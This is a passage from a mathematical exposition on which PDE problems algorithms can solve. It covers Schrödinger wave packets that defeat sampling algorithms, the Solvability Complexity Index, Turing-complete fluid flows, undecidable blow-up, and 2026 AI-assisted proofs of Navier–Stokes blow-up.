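$$\psi(x,1)=(2\pi)^{-1/4}e^{-x^2/4}e^{ikx},$$

a bell-shaped wave with momentum $k$. Its $L^2$ norm is 1 on the whole line and about 0.83 on $O$, for every $k$. A packet with momentum $k$ travels at speed $2k$, so at time 0 it was centred at $-2k$. It was also slightly wider, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$ instead of 1. With $k=510$ the initial packet sits around $-1020$, outside the region that the algorithm examined.

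The packet's tail still reaches into $[-1000,1000]$. Multiplying the initial packet by a smooth function that is 0 on $[-1000,1000]$ and 1 outside $[-1001,1001]$ removes it. This deletes less than $10^{-40}$ of the probability, which changes the state by less than $10^{-20}$ in the $L^2$ norm. The equation does not magnify that change, so the trimmed and original solutions still differ by less than $10^{-20}$ at time 1. The trimmed state is smooth, computable and rapidly decaying, so it belongs to the class for every $\rho$.

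Every reading of the trimmed state is 0, as it is for the zero state, so the algorithm reads the same points and returns $f$ for both. The two true solutions differ by about 0.83 on $O$, so $f$ is wrong by at least 0.41 for one of them. An algorithm that reads points further out than 1000 fails on a faster packet that starts further away.

The argument does not depend on how the algorithm processes its readings, so the theorem covers every general algorithm. Colbrook and Drysdale (2025), in *Universal Methods for Nonlinear Spectral Problems*, give another reason to prove impossibility for general algorithms, which is that such a proof shows the difficulty comes from the problem and not from a limit on the allowed operations.

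The theorem rules out one algorithm for the whole class, although each packet on its own has an explicit solution. There are also single fixed states for which no program can approximate the solution to every accuracy, but they must decay very slowly. One example uses the numbers $a_1,a_2,\dots$ behind the uncomputable sum $s=\sum_k4^{-a_k}$, with a smooth bump of norm $2^{-a_k}$ between $k$ and $k+1$ for each $k$. A program can compute this state at any point, because only the nearby bump matters. But the squared norm of the whole state is $s$, and the equation preserves the norm, so a program that approximated the solution to any accuracy in $L^2$ would also compute $s$. This obstacle cannot arise for a fixed state in the domain of $S^\rho$ with $\rho>0$, because its decay has some finite bound that can be written into a program.

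### Why cutting off the domain does not help

Most solvers need a bounded region, so the usual approach to an equation on the whole line is to choose a distance $R$, solve the equation on $[-R,R]$, and impose boundary conditions that let waves leave without reflecting. Engquist and Majda developed such conditions in the 1970s.

For any one state, a suitable $R$ exists, since the probability of finding the particle beyond $R$ tends to zero as $R$ grows. But no algorithm can always compute $R$ from the samples and the desired error. If one could, combining it with a standard method on $[-R,R]$ would give an algorithm that the theorem excludes. Becker and Hansen note that Engquist and Majda's original results guarantee only that suitable conditions exist. In practice, people usually set them by rule of thumb.

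A common rule is to enlarge $R$ until the answer stops changing. For the trimmed packet, $R=10$, $R=100$ and $R=1000$ all give zero. A user would reasonably stop there, and the answer would be wrong by about 0.83 on $O$.

Other approaches have a similar gap. Series-expansion methods first replace space by a discrete set of points. A fine enough discretisation exists, but in general no algorithm can compute how fine it must be. Expanding the solution in Hermite functions (bell curves multiplied by polynomials) gives error bounds on the whole space, but these bounds assume properties of the true solution that the user may not know.

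### How much prior knowledge is enough?

The packets show what the algorithm lacks, which is a limit on distance and a limit on speed. For a free particle on a line, the effect of both limits is explicit:

$$\|x\,\psi(\cdot,t)\|\le\|x\,\varphi_0\|+2t\,\|\varphi_0'\|,$$

with $L^2$ norms throughout. The part of the solution beyond distance $R$ therefore has norm at most $\big(\|x\varphi_0\|+2T\|\varphi_0'\|\big)/R$. If the user knows that both norms are at most 1 and $T=1$, then $R=3000$ leaves out at most 0.001. The packet with $k=510$ has $\|x\varphi_0\|\approx1020$ and $\|\varphi_0'\|\approx510$, so it does not belong to this smaller class.

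Knowing only where the particle starts is not enough. Becker and Hansen give the example of a state equal to 1 on $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$ and 0 elsewhere. Because of its jumps, the state contains arbitrarily fast waves, and $\|x\psi\|$ is infinite at every later time.

Their main positive theorem covers any number of dimensions and many potentials. It measures a state by a weighted Sobolev norm,

$$\|\varphi\|_{\rho,\eta}^2=\int(1+|\xi|^2)^{\rho}\,|\hat\varphi(\xi)|^2\,d\xi+\int(1+|x|^2)^{\eta}\,|\varphi(x)|^2\,dx,$$

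where $\hat\varphi(\xi)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $\xi$ in $\varphi$. A bound on the first integral limits the fast waves, and a bound on the second limits the distant mass. The user must know a bound on this norm with $\eta=2$ and $\rho$ slightly above 2. The user must also know, for every bounded box, how large $\varphi_0$ can be and how much it can go up and down there. Without that, point samples would say little about the values between them. The potential may grow as fast as $|x|^2$ and may have singularities such as the $1/|x|$ of an electric charge, provided the user has bounds on its size, its local smoothness and its behaviour near the singularities.

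Under these assumptions a single algorithm reaches any $\varepsilon$. It works in this order:

1. From the known bounds, compute a bound on the weighted norm of the solution at all times up to $T$.
2. Use it to choose $R$. Solving inside a ball of radius $R$, with zero boundary values, gives a squared error of at most $A/R+B/R^2$, where the algorithm can compute $A$ and $B$.
3. Smooth out the potential close to each singularity.
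4. Choose a grid spacing and a time step for a standard scheme with a proven error bound.
5. Choose how many samples of the state and the potential to take.

Each step depends on the particular state only through the known bounds, so if the potential has no singularities, a single limit on the running time applies to every input in the class. This limit can be large because the squared error falls like $1/R$, so making the error ten times smaller requires a distance $R$ about a hundred times greater. Outward forces increase the required distance further. In one of the examples, an outward force proportional to the distance from the origin widens a bell-shaped state by a factor of $\sqrt{\cosh 2t}$, which is about 105 at $t=5$.

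For bounded potentials that satisfy mild conditions, the assumptions can be weaker, and a known bound on $\|S^\nu\varphi_0\|$ for some fixed $\nu>0$, however small, is enough. The positive result also extends to some one-dimensional nonlinear Schrödinger equations whose nonlinear term spreads the wave out. If the term concentrates the wave instead, the solution can blow up, and predicting the blow-up is a separate question.

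On a lattice, where the particle hops between neighbouring sites, a known bound on decay is enough, without any bound on smoothness. A free particle on a lattice has a maximum speed, so a packet that starts far enough away cannot arrive in a given time, whatever its momentum.

As printed, the impossibility theorem also states that no algorithm exists for the whole-line solution, even when the user knows a bound on the weighted norm. That cannot be right for large $\rho$, because the positive theorem provides such an algorithm. The proof moves a bump of fixed size further and further out, and for $\rho>0$ the bump's weighted norm eventually exceeds the bound.

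### One extra number

Information other than a bound on distance or speed can also help. *Computing semigroups with error control* (Colbrook, 2021) gives an algorithm for a very broad class of linear evolution equations. The algorithm reads the initial state's norm and its coefficients in a fixed basis, such as the Hermite functions. It can then reach any accuracy for every $L^2$ initial state, without assuming smoothness or decay.

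Knowing the norm lets an algorithm detect a missing packet. Suppose the coefficients read so far are all nearly zero. If the norm is 0, there is no packet to find. If the norm is 1, the packet must appear in later coefficients, so the algorithm keeps reading until the squares of the coefficients add up to nearly 1. It always finishes, but the search can take arbitrarily long, so no single time limit works for the whole class.

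Colbrook's method also avoids choosing a cut-off in advance. It writes the solution as an integral over a curve in the complex plane. Each point $z$ on the curve requires solving $(A-z)w=u_0$, where $A$ is the operator in $u_t=Au$ and $u_0$ is the initial state. The algorithm raises the cut-off for each equation until it can prove that the error is small enough.

The format of the input has the same effect. Zhong's algorithm for a single quantum particle receives the initial state as approximations with a known $L^2$ error, which limits how much of the state they can miss. Weihrauch and Zhong (2001), in *Is the Linear Schrödinger Propagator Turing Computable?*, also considered the $L^p$ norms, which use the $p$th power in place of the square. The solution operator is computable in $L^p$ only when $p=2$, and for other $p$ the equation can magnify errors without limit.

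### An unbounded class that is still computable

Becker and Hansen show that an algorithm with only point samples can solve the equation without a bound on the smoothness or decay of its inputs. One example is the set of untrimmed packets with momentum $k=1,2,3,\dots$, each aimed to arrive at the origin at time $T$. Their weighted norm grows with $k$ for every choice of $\rho$ and $\eta$ except $\rho=\eta=0$, yet one algorithm solves the equation for all of them.

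It needs only the value at the origin. For $T=1$ and packets of the width used above, that value has size

$$|\varphi_0(0)|=(4\pi)^{-1/4}e^{-k^2/2}\approx0.53\,e^{-k^2/2}.$$

A reading of about 0.0059 therefore means $k=3$, and the algorithm outputs the known solution for $k=3$. The states are very spread out, but there are so few that a single reading identifies each one.

If readings have finite precision, adding the zero state to the class makes the problem unsolvable. An algorithm that receives only zeros must stop at some point, and a packet with large enough $k$ would have given the same readings, so the algorithm can't tell the packet from the zero state. If the algorithm could instead read the value at the origin exactly and test whether it is zero, the larger class would still be solvable.

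Becker and Hansen conclude that searching for necessary conditions on the initial state is not very informative. They propose sorting classes of inputs by whether an algorithm exists for them.

### Counting limits

Problems that no algorithm can solve to a chosen accuracy differ in difficulty, and some can still be solved in the limit. In the problem of the distant packet, suppose the slope of $\varphi_0$ at $x$ is also guaranteed to be at most $1+|x|$. The fast packets obey this limit when $T=1$, so the impossibility proof still applies. But an algorithm can now solve the equation on $[-1,1]$, then on $[-2,2]$, and so on, with more and more samples. For every state these answers converge to the solution, but the algorithm can't determine at any stage how close its answer is.

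The Solvability Complexity Index (SCI) measures this kind of difficulty by the smallest height of a tower of algorithms that solves the problem. A tower of height one is a sequence $\Gamma_1,\Gamma_2,\dots$ whose outputs converge to the answer for every input. A tower of height two is a family $\Gamma_{n_2,n_1}$. For each fixed $n_2$, the outputs converge as $n_1$ grows, and these limits converge to the answer as $n_2$ grows.

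One limit may not be enough, for example when deciding whether an infinite list of zeros and ones contains infinitely many ones. Let $\Gamma_{n_2,n_1}$ answer "yes" if the first $n_1$ entries contain at least $n_2$ ones, and "no" otherwise. As $n_1$ grows, the answer settles on whether the whole list has at least $n_2$ ones. As $n_2$ then grows, it settles on the correct answer. The limits must be taken in this order, because letting $n_2$ grow first always gives "no". No sequence of algorithms $\Gamma_n$ with a single index converges to the correct answer for every list.

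The hierarchy also separates problems with the same number of limits by what is known before the limits are reached. Several standard examples concern the spectrum of an operator. For a quantum system, the spectrum is the set of energies the system can have. *Computing Spectral Size* (Colbrook, Embree and Fillman, 2024) classifies several measures of the spectrum's size. Its results for the quantities in the table assume that an algorithm can cover the spectrum with finitely many intervals, to a known accuracy.

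| Class | What the algorithm provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_0$ | the exact answer after finitely many steps | whether the first ten entries of a list contain a one |
| $\Delta_1$ | one limit, with an error of at most $2^{-n}$ at step $n$ | the Schrödinger solution with known bounds |
| $\Sigma_1$ | one limit, approached from below | the spectrum of an infinite diagonal matrix |
| $\Pi_1$ | one limit, approached from above | the total length of a spectrum |
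| $\Delta_2$ | one limit, with no known rate | the box-counting dimension of a fractal spectrum |
| $\Sigma_2$ | two limits, the last from below | the Hausdorff dimension of a fractal spectrum |

$\Delta_1$ is computability in Turing's sense. Becker and Hansen use computing the spectrum of an infinite diagonal matrix as the simplest spectral problem outside $\Delta_1$. The spectrum consists of the diagonal entries and their limit points. An algorithm that has read a million zeros on the diagonal cannot rule out a one as the next entry, so it cannot bound its error. But every entry it has found belongs to the spectrum, which is what "from below" means. Colbrook and Drysdale report that computing the spectrum of an arbitrary bounded operator requires exactly three limits.

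The class also depends on what information the algorithm has. If it can compute only upper bounds on the distance from a point to the spectrum, and no covering intervals, most of the quantities Colbrook and colleagues study need one more limit.

A problem that needs more than one limit cannot have error control, because an algorithm that returned an answer within $2^{-n}$ for every $n$ would give a tower of height one. *Computing Spectra* (2015) shows that, for any input and $\varepsilon$, some choice of indices in a tower for such a problem gives an answer within $\varepsilon$, but no algorithm can compute such indices from the input and $\varepsilon$.

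Problems in $\Sigma_1$ and $\Pi_1$ are still useful for proofs, because algorithms for them give one-sided answers that are never wrong. If someone conjectures that a region contains no energies of a system, a $\Sigma_1$ algorithm that finds one there disproves the conjecture. One-sided certainty was also enough for the computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, which, as Becker and Hansen point out, relied on decision problems outside $\Delta_1$.

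### How the SCI relates to classical computability

General algorithms may apply any function to what they read. This freedom strengthens the impossibility theorems but weakens any positive result that relies on it. Suppose an algorithm reads a whole number $n$ and must report whether the $n$th polynomial equation has an integer solution. A general algorithm can use the function that gives the right answer, so the problem has SCI 0, although no Turing machine can solve it.

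*Foundational Analysis of the Solvability Complexity Index* (Sorg, 2026) examines this gap by defining a classical version of the SCI, the least number of successive limits needed to solve a problem when an ordinary machine with approximate input does the rest of the computation. For some problems whose SCI for general algorithms is 0, the classical version is infinite, so no finite number of limits is enough. Sorg concludes that the SCI for general algorithms is not a model of computation. The number of limits has a computational meaning only if we also specify what the algorithm may read and do.

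He also considers repairs. Requiring every intermediate limit to depend on finitely many readings is too strict, because every finite height above one then becomes one. The repair that works requires a single machine to produce the whole family $\Gamma_{n_k,\dots,n_1}$, instead of a separate unexplained algorithm for each choice of indices. He proposes intermediate versions that allow only certain well-behaved functions, such as continuous ones, to process the readings.

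This criticism does not undermine the Schrödinger results. Becker and Hansen prove impossibility for general algorithms, which include any algorithm a real machine can run, and they prove their positive results with explicit algorithms. Those algorithms use exact arithmetic and exact comparisons on real numbers, an idealisation due to Blum, Shub and Smale. Adding the zero state to the packet class shows that this idealisation can matter. Becker and Hansen expect their methods to carry over to Turing machines with minor changes, and Colbrook and Drysdale say the same about theirs, since the rounding errors vanish in the first limit.

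The recent paper *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* classifies solution values of the Dirichlet problem, the problem of finding a steady state inside a region from its values on the boundary. It uses the classical scale of Zheng and Weihrauch, which Boche and Pohl applied to waves, and needs only the first two layers. Unlike the SCI, which classifies a problem together with all its inputs, this scale classifies individual numbers.

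### The same limit for a neural solver

Computability therefore depends on the equation, the class of inputs, the readings the algorithm can take, and the norm that measures the error. The free Schrödinger equation on a line is computable for some classes of inputs and not for others, regardless of the network architecture or training data.

The trimmed packet gives a particularly simple example of a PINN reaching zero loss with a wrong solution. Suppose we train the PINN on the region $[-1000,1000]$, with zero boundary values, for times between 0 and 1. The network that returns zero everywhere satisfies the equation, the boundary data and the initial data exactly, so its loss is zero. But in the true solution, the particle has a probability of about 68 per cent of being between $-1$ and 1 at time 1.

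A neural operator has the same difficulty with its sensors, but prior knowledge of the initial state can guide where to place them. Suppose $\|x\varphi_0\|$ and $\|\varphi_0'\|$ are both at most 1. If the sensors cover only $[-10,10]$, a bump of norm 0.09 just outside this interval satisfies both bounds and gives the same readings as the zero state. The operator must then be wrong by at least 0.045 on one of the two, at every later time. If the sensors cover $[-1000,1000]$, the part of the state beyond them has norm at most 0.001, and its contribution to the error stays within that limit as the state evolves. An experimenter who knows the size of the trap and an upper limit on the particle's energy can often supply such bounds. The sensors must also be close enough together to resolve the fastest waves that the energy limit allows.

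## Can an algorithm predict blow-up or long-term behaviour?

When the nonlinear term in a nonlinear Schrödinger equation concentrates the wave, the solution can blow up, meaning it becomes infinite after a finite time. A solver then has to determine whether a solution still exists at the requested time.

### A threshold for blow-up

The focusing quintic Schrödinger equation on a line is

$$i\,\psi_t=-\psi_{xx}-|\psi|^4\psi,\qquad \psi(x,0)=\varphi_0(x).$$

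The last term acts like a potential well that is deepest where the wave is largest, so the wave attracts itself. The term $-\psi_{xx}$ pulls it apart. Two quantities stay constant as long as the solution exists, the mass $M$ and the energy $E$:

$$M=\int|\psi|^2dx,\qquad E=\int\Big(\tfrac12|\psi_x|^2-\tfrac16|\psi|^6\Big)dx.$$

The two effects balance exactly for the bell-shaped wave $Q(x)=3^{1/4}\operatorname{sech}^{1/2}(2x)$. A solution that starts from $Q$ is $e^{it}Q(x)$, which keeps its shape for ever. Its mass is $M_Q=\sqrt3\,\pi/2\approx2.72$. Weinstein proved in 1983 that every solution with less mass than this also lasts for ever. His inequality is

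$$E\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(1-\frac{M^2}{M_Q^2}\Big)\int|\psi_x|^2dx.$$

If $M<M_Q$, the bracket is positive, so the constant energy limits the slope of the wave at all times. Since the mass is also limited, the wave cannot blow up.

At or above $M_Q$, both outcomes occur. A solution with negative energy $E$ must blow up if its spread $\int x^2|\psi|^2dx$ is finite. The second time derivative of the spread equals $16E$, so if the solution existed for all time, the spread would eventually become negative, which is impossible.

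A solution with mass exactly $M_Q$ can also blow up. The initial state $e^{-ix^2/4}Q(x)$ has the same probability density as $Q$ at every point, but the extra factor sets the wave moving inwards. The wave's height at the centre at time $t$ is $3^{1/4}/\sqrt{1-t}$, which becomes infinite at time 1.

Holmer and Roudenko worked out a similar threshold for the cubic equation in three dimensions, using a standing wave like $Q$. It applies to initial states with finite spread whose product of mass and energy is below the standing wave's. The solution lasts forever if $\|\varphi_0\|\,\|\nabla\varphi_0\|$ is below the standing wave's value, and blows up if it is above.

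### Nearly identical states with opposite fates

Becker and Hansen asked whether an algorithm can read $\varphi_0$ at finitely many points and report whether the solution will blow up. They considered the cubic equation in three dimensions and a family of equations that includes the quintic one in one dimension. The algorithm also receives the kind of bounds that were enough for the linear equation, including a bound $C$ on the weighted norm of $\varphi_0$.

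Samples are not enough here for any algorithm to decide whether a solution blows up. Becker and Hansen consider sequences of longer and longer computations whose yes-or-no answers eventually settle on the correct one. They prove that no such sequence can guarantee that all its "yes" answers are correct, or that all its "no" answers are. Blow-up can therefore be neither verified nor falsified from samples, so it lies outside both $\Sigma_1$ and $\Pi_1$.

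For the quintic equation, the two states above give a short proof. Suppose every "yes" is right. When we run the computations on $e^{-ix^2/4}Q$, which blows up, the answer is "yes" at some stage, after the algorithm has read finitely many points. If we then reduce the wave very slightly and smoothly on a small interval between two of those points, the readings are the same, so the answer is still "yes". But the mass is now below $M_Q$, so the new solution exists for all time and the "yes" is wrong.

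Suppose instead that every "no" is right. When the computations are run on $Q$, the answer at some stage is "no". Raising $Q$ very slightly between two of the points leaves the readings unchanged. But $Q$ has zero energy, and any small enough increase of this kind makes the energy negative, so the new solution blows up. If the energy falls to $-10^{-6}$, for example, blow-up happens before time 460.

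The theorem as printed allows any $C>0$, but $C$ has to be large enough to admit states on both sides of the threshold. If $C$ is small, every solution exists for all time, so "no" is always the correct answer to whether a solution blows up.

In the linear problem, the distant packet was a large difference in a region the algorithm had not sampled. Here the two states are almost equal in every norm, so knowing more about their smoothness or decay would not separate them. The difficulty is that the correct answer jumps, as the step function does at zero.

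Away from the jump, an algorithm can often determine whether the solution blows up. Given the known bounds and a little extra smoothness, it can compute the mass and energy to any accuracy. If the mass is provably below $M_Q$, the solution exists for all time, and if the energy is provably negative, the solution blows up. Becker and Hansen conclude that there is "very little point of numerical computation of the focusing NLS" without extra knowledge that rules out blow-up. That seems too strong, since computing the mass rules out blow-up for every state below the threshold.

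Numerical solutions can fail to show blow-up. Becker and Hansen show that the focusing equation on a lattice is always computable, given a known bound on decay. On a grid with spacing $h$ the mass is $M = h\sum_k|v_k|^2$, so no grid value can exceed $\sqrt{M/h}$, which is about 165 for $M=2.72$ and $h=0.0001$. A grid method that conserves mass therefore returns finite values at every time, even after the true solution has blown up.

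A PINN has the same weakness. Suppose we train one up to time 2 with initial data $e^{-ix^2/4}Q$. If we scale this data down by one part in a billion, the exact solution exists for all time. That solution has zero PDE residual, and its mean-square error in the initial data is below $10^{-17}$. A network that reproduced it would have almost zero loss up to time 2, although the problem it was trained on has no solution after time 1.

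### Flows that carry out computations

Undecidability can also arise when the algorithm knows its input exactly. This happens with equations that can imitate a computer.

A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite list of internal states. At each step it reads the cell, writes a symbol there, moves the head by at most one cell and changes its internal state, all according to a fixed table. It stops if it enters a special halting state. The halting problem is to decide whether a given machine will stop on a given input.

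No algorithm solves the halting problem. Suppose a program $H$ did. We could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program, uses $H$ to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. $D$ halts on its own text exactly when $H$ predicts that it will not, so $H$ is wrong. The problem is also undecidable for a single universal machine, which can run any program written on its tape.

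In the early 1990s Cristopher Moore showed how motion can carry out these steps. We can turn the tape into a point $(x,y)$ in a square. The symbols from the head rightwards give the base-3 digits of $x$, with the digit 2 standing for a 1, and the symbols to the left of the head give the digits of $y$. Suppose the tape reads 1, 0, 1 from the head rightwards and is otherwise zero. Then $x=\tfrac23+\tfrac2{27}=\tfrac{20}{27}$ and $y=0$. If the rule is to write a 1 and move right, the new point is

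$$x'=3x-2=\tfrac29,\qquad y'=\tfrac{y+2}{3}=\tfrac23,$$

which is the code of the new tape. Each step stretches part of the square by 3 in one direction and shrinks it by 3 in the other. This preserves area, as the flow of an incompressible fluid can. The digit 1 never occurs, which leaves gaps between the parts, so a smooth map can move them separately. A separate copy of the square for each internal state completes the encoding.

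These steps can be turned into a flow of fluid around the inside of a ring. Consider a disc that cuts across the ring. A particle that leaves the disc at a point $p$ returns to it at some point $f(p)$. If $f$ carries out one step of a universal machine, each trip around the ring performs one step of the computation. The machine halts if and only if the particle eventually enters the part of the disc that represents the halting state, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether the particle ever reaches that region.

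Cardona, Miranda, Peralta-Salas and Presas showed in 2021 that such a flow can obey the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. *Universality in computable dynamical systems* (2025), a survey, describes their result that a steady Euler flow on a three-dimensional space can carry out the steps of any Turing machine in this way. In a steady flow, the fluid moves but its velocity at each point never changes. The construction uses a correspondence, due to Sullivan and to Etnyre and Ghrist, between steady Euler flows and certain vector fields from contact geometry.

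That correspondence does not cover viscous fluids, but Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, extended the idea to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. They used harmonic flows, which have no divergence and no curl. The viscous term is zero for such a flow, whatever the viscosity, and a pressure of $-\tfrac12|u|^2$ balances the acceleration. They start with a curved space that has a harmonic flow without stagnation points and choose a solid ring inside it. They then change how distances are measured inside the ring, but not outside it, so that a flow with the required return map $f$ is harmonic.

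### Programming a blow-up

These computing flows stay smooth forever, so they are not evidence of blow-up. Terence Tao proposed a programme in 2016 that links computation to blow-up. If a velocity field $u(x,t)$ solves the Navier–Stokes equations without a force, so does $2u(2x,4t)$, which is half the size, moves twice as fast and goes through the same evolution in a quarter of the time. Suppose a swirl of fluid could act as a machine that builds a working half-size copy of itself and passes its energy to the copy. If the first copy took one unit of time, the next would take a quarter, the third a sixteenth, and the infinite series would finish by time $\tfrac43$. Speeds would double at each stage, while the energy each copy needed would halve.

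Tao carried out a version of this for an averaged form of the equations that keeps their energy balance, using components that behave like logic gates. Dyhr and colleagues point out that if such machines could run in a real fluid, predicting the fluid's long-term behaviour would be as hard as solving the halting problem.

For ordinary differential equations (ODEs), in which a finite list of numbers evolves in time, the programme has succeeded. Huynh (2024), in *A simple geometric construction of an ODE with undecidable blow-ups*, gives a smooth ODE whose solution blows up in finite time if and only if a universal Turing machine halts. The construction has five steps:

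1. Represent the machine as a smooth map on a four-dimensional surface, with one region for each internal state.
2. Turn the map into a flow on a closed five-dimensional surface, so that each unit of time performs one step of the machine.
3. Place this surface in ordinary space of, say, 11 dimensions, with one coordinate that equals 1 exactly on the halting region.
4. Deform the space so that the surface lies in a ball and touches its boundary only at the halting region.
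5. Stretch the ball by $x\mapsto x/\sqrt{1-|x|^2}$, which sends its boundary to infinity.

A trajectory that reaches the halting region now goes to infinity. If the machine halts after a million steps, the solution blows up at about time one million. If the machine never halts, the solution stays bounded forever. Huynh notes that Graça, Buescu and Campagnolo had already reached a similar conclusion in 2008 by more technical methods, and leaves fluids for future work.

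This undecidability is weaker than the Schrödinger result in that blow-up, when it occurs, can be verified by simulating the machine until it halts. But it is stronger in another way, because the algorithm reads its whole input, a finite list of symbols, so better measurements would not help.

### How far the computing flows reach

These flows have little bearing on a tank of water, mainly because of the space they are defined in. The viscous flows of Dyhr and colleagues require a change in how distances are measured that is "generally not small". In a flat periodic box, the only harmonic flows are uniform streams, which compute nothing. In ordinary unbounded space, a viscous flow with finite energy and no force cannot be steady, because friction slows it down. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), an overview of computation in physical systems, mentions Turing-complete flows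 without viscosity (Euler flows) in Euclidean space, but these have infinite energy.

The undecidable question also concerns unlimited time. For any fixed time, an algorithm can compute a particle's position to any accuracy, because the flow is smooth and explicitly given. This may take a lot of computation. Each step of the machine can triple an error in $x$, so an error of $10^{-16}$ in the starting point can grow to the size of the square after 34 steps.

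Noise is a more basic obstacle. In a tank one metre across, the twenty-first cell to the right of the head would correspond to a shift in position of about $10^{-10}$ metres, the size of an atom. Any fixed amount of noise therefore leaves only finitely many usable cells. A machine with a finite tape must either halt or repeat a configuration, so an observer can decide whether it halts. The 2008 ODE construction tolerates small errors because it encodes the tape in whole numbers, which stay a fixed distance apart. But those numbers can grow without limit, so the solution needs unlimited space.

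The constructions use specially designed flows. They show that no algorithm can answer correctly for every flow and every starting point, but they give no estimate of how often an algorithm would fail on ordinary flows.

### The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026

While Tao's route to blow-up in real fluids remained unfinished, another succeeded. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. The equations are

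$$u_t+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0,$$

where $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ an external force.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations. Statement A is that, without a force, every smooth initial flow that decays suitably at large distances leads to a smooth solution for all time. Statement B is the same for flows that repeat periodically in space. Statement C is that, for some smooth initial flow and smooth force, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. Statement D is the periodic version of C. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D. For every positive viscosity, it gives a smooth force that is zero outside a bounded region of space and time. Under this force, the maximum speed of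 a fluid that starts at rest grows without bound as $t$ approaches 1, while its kinetic energy stays bounded.

Any incompressible flow solves the equations if we define the force as the flow's residual in the unforced equations. For a flow that blows up, this force would normally be infinite. The difficulty is to find a blow-up flow whose residual stays smooth right up to the singular time, even though the separate terms in the residual become infinite.

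The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. Let $\tau=1-t$ be the time left before blow-up. The core's radius shrinks like $\tau^{1/2}$, its speed grows like $\tau^{-1/2-h}$ and its energy falls like $\tau^{1/2-3h}$, where $h$ is a fixed number below $0.01$. When $\tau=10^{-6}$, up to constant factors, the core is a thousand times narrower and over a thousand times faster than at the start, with about a thousandth of the energy.

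In the core, the flow's own pressure, momentum and viscosity nearly balance. In the ring-shaped zone around it, where the vortex joins the slower outer flow, the residual would become infinite, so OpenAI adds a sequence of small oscillating pulses there. The pulses grow by drawing energy from the surrounding shear, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the residual. Further corrections leave only the smooth force.

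Language-model agents found the proof. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalising the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours. Researchers have used neural PDE solvers to search for blow-up profiles, but none produced this proof.

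The formal proof differs from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found, for example, an estimate that uses four extra derivatives on paper and five in Lean. A bound on the flow of energy due to pressure also has a different form and proof in each version. They conclude that the Lean code establishes the theorem but not the written argument, on which they take no position. Readers can therefore rely on the blow-up result, but should check the written proof's intermediate estimates before reusing them.

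Proving C and D did not settle statements A and B, which involve no force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations without any force. Their proof, also formalised in Lean, starts from a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then uses rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution lies nearby. With Matei Coiculescu they also proved blow-up for the unforced Euler equations, as OpenAI had done in September.

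### What blow-up in fluids means for a solver

Smooth data do not guarantee a smooth solution in three dimensions. Error estimates for fluid solvers usually assume that the solution is smooth up to the final time, and their constants depend on its derivatives. A user has to justify that assumption for the flow being solved, because it fails at time 1 for the flow driven by OpenAI's force.

The choice of norm matters here as it did for waves. The energy of OpenAI's core tends to zero as the singularity approaches, so missing the core completely would add only a small amount to a solver's $L^2$ error, but its error in the maximum norm would grow without limit. The core also becomes too small to resolve on a grid. If the region is one unit across and the grid has 1,000 points in each direction, then about a millionth of a time unit before blow-up the core is already narrower than one grid cell.

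Proving that blow-up is undecidable in the sense of the halting problem would require an infinite family of exactly described flows that encode the runs of a universal machine. A single example is not enough, because for one fully specified force known to cause blow-up, a program that prints "yes" gives the right answer. Neither the vortex in OpenAI's proof nor the repeating flow of Alpöge and Buckmaster carries out a computation. As of late 2026, no one appears to have proved that blow-up in a fluid is undecidable in this sense.

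A milder limit does follow. Suppose we multiply OpenAI's force by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The fluid stays at rest at $\lambda=0$ and blows up at $\lambda=1$, so the answer to whether it blows up must change at some $\lambda$ in this range. An algorithm that reads $\lambda$ only to finite precision cannot always answer correctly, for the same reason that it cannot compute the step function.

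An algorithm can still confirm that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations stays smooth up to a fixed final time. Chernyshenko, Constantin, Robinson and Titi showed in 2007 that a sufficiently accurate numerical solution can prove this. Refining the calculation eventually produces the proof if the flow is smooth up to that time. But if the flow blows up, refinement never succeeds, and the user cannot tell from the failures alone whether the flow has a singularity or the grid is still too coarse.

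## How costly can a computable solution be?

A single algorithm can compute the temperature in a heated rod to any accuracy from approximate data, but the time it needs depends on the method and the accuracy required. The simplest finite-difference method divides the rod into steps of length $h$ and has an error of about $h^2$. It needs about $h^{-2}$ time steps, so its total work grows like $h^{-3}$. Each further correct decimal digit multiplies the work by $10^{3/2}\approx32$, and ten further digits multiply it by $10^{15}$. The polynomial-time standard of Braverman and Cook is much stricter and requires the work to grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. For an initial temperature such as $\sin x$, the explicit formula for the solution meets this standard. Whether some method meets it for every initial temperature that is itself computable in polynomial time depends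 on an unsolved problem about the complexity of counting.

### Checking, finding and counting

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the length of the input. Its standard example is a Boolean formula, whose variables are each 1 (true) or 0 (false):

$$(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\lnot x_1\lor x_3\lor x_4)\land(\lnot x_2\lor\lnot x_3).$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when every clause is true.

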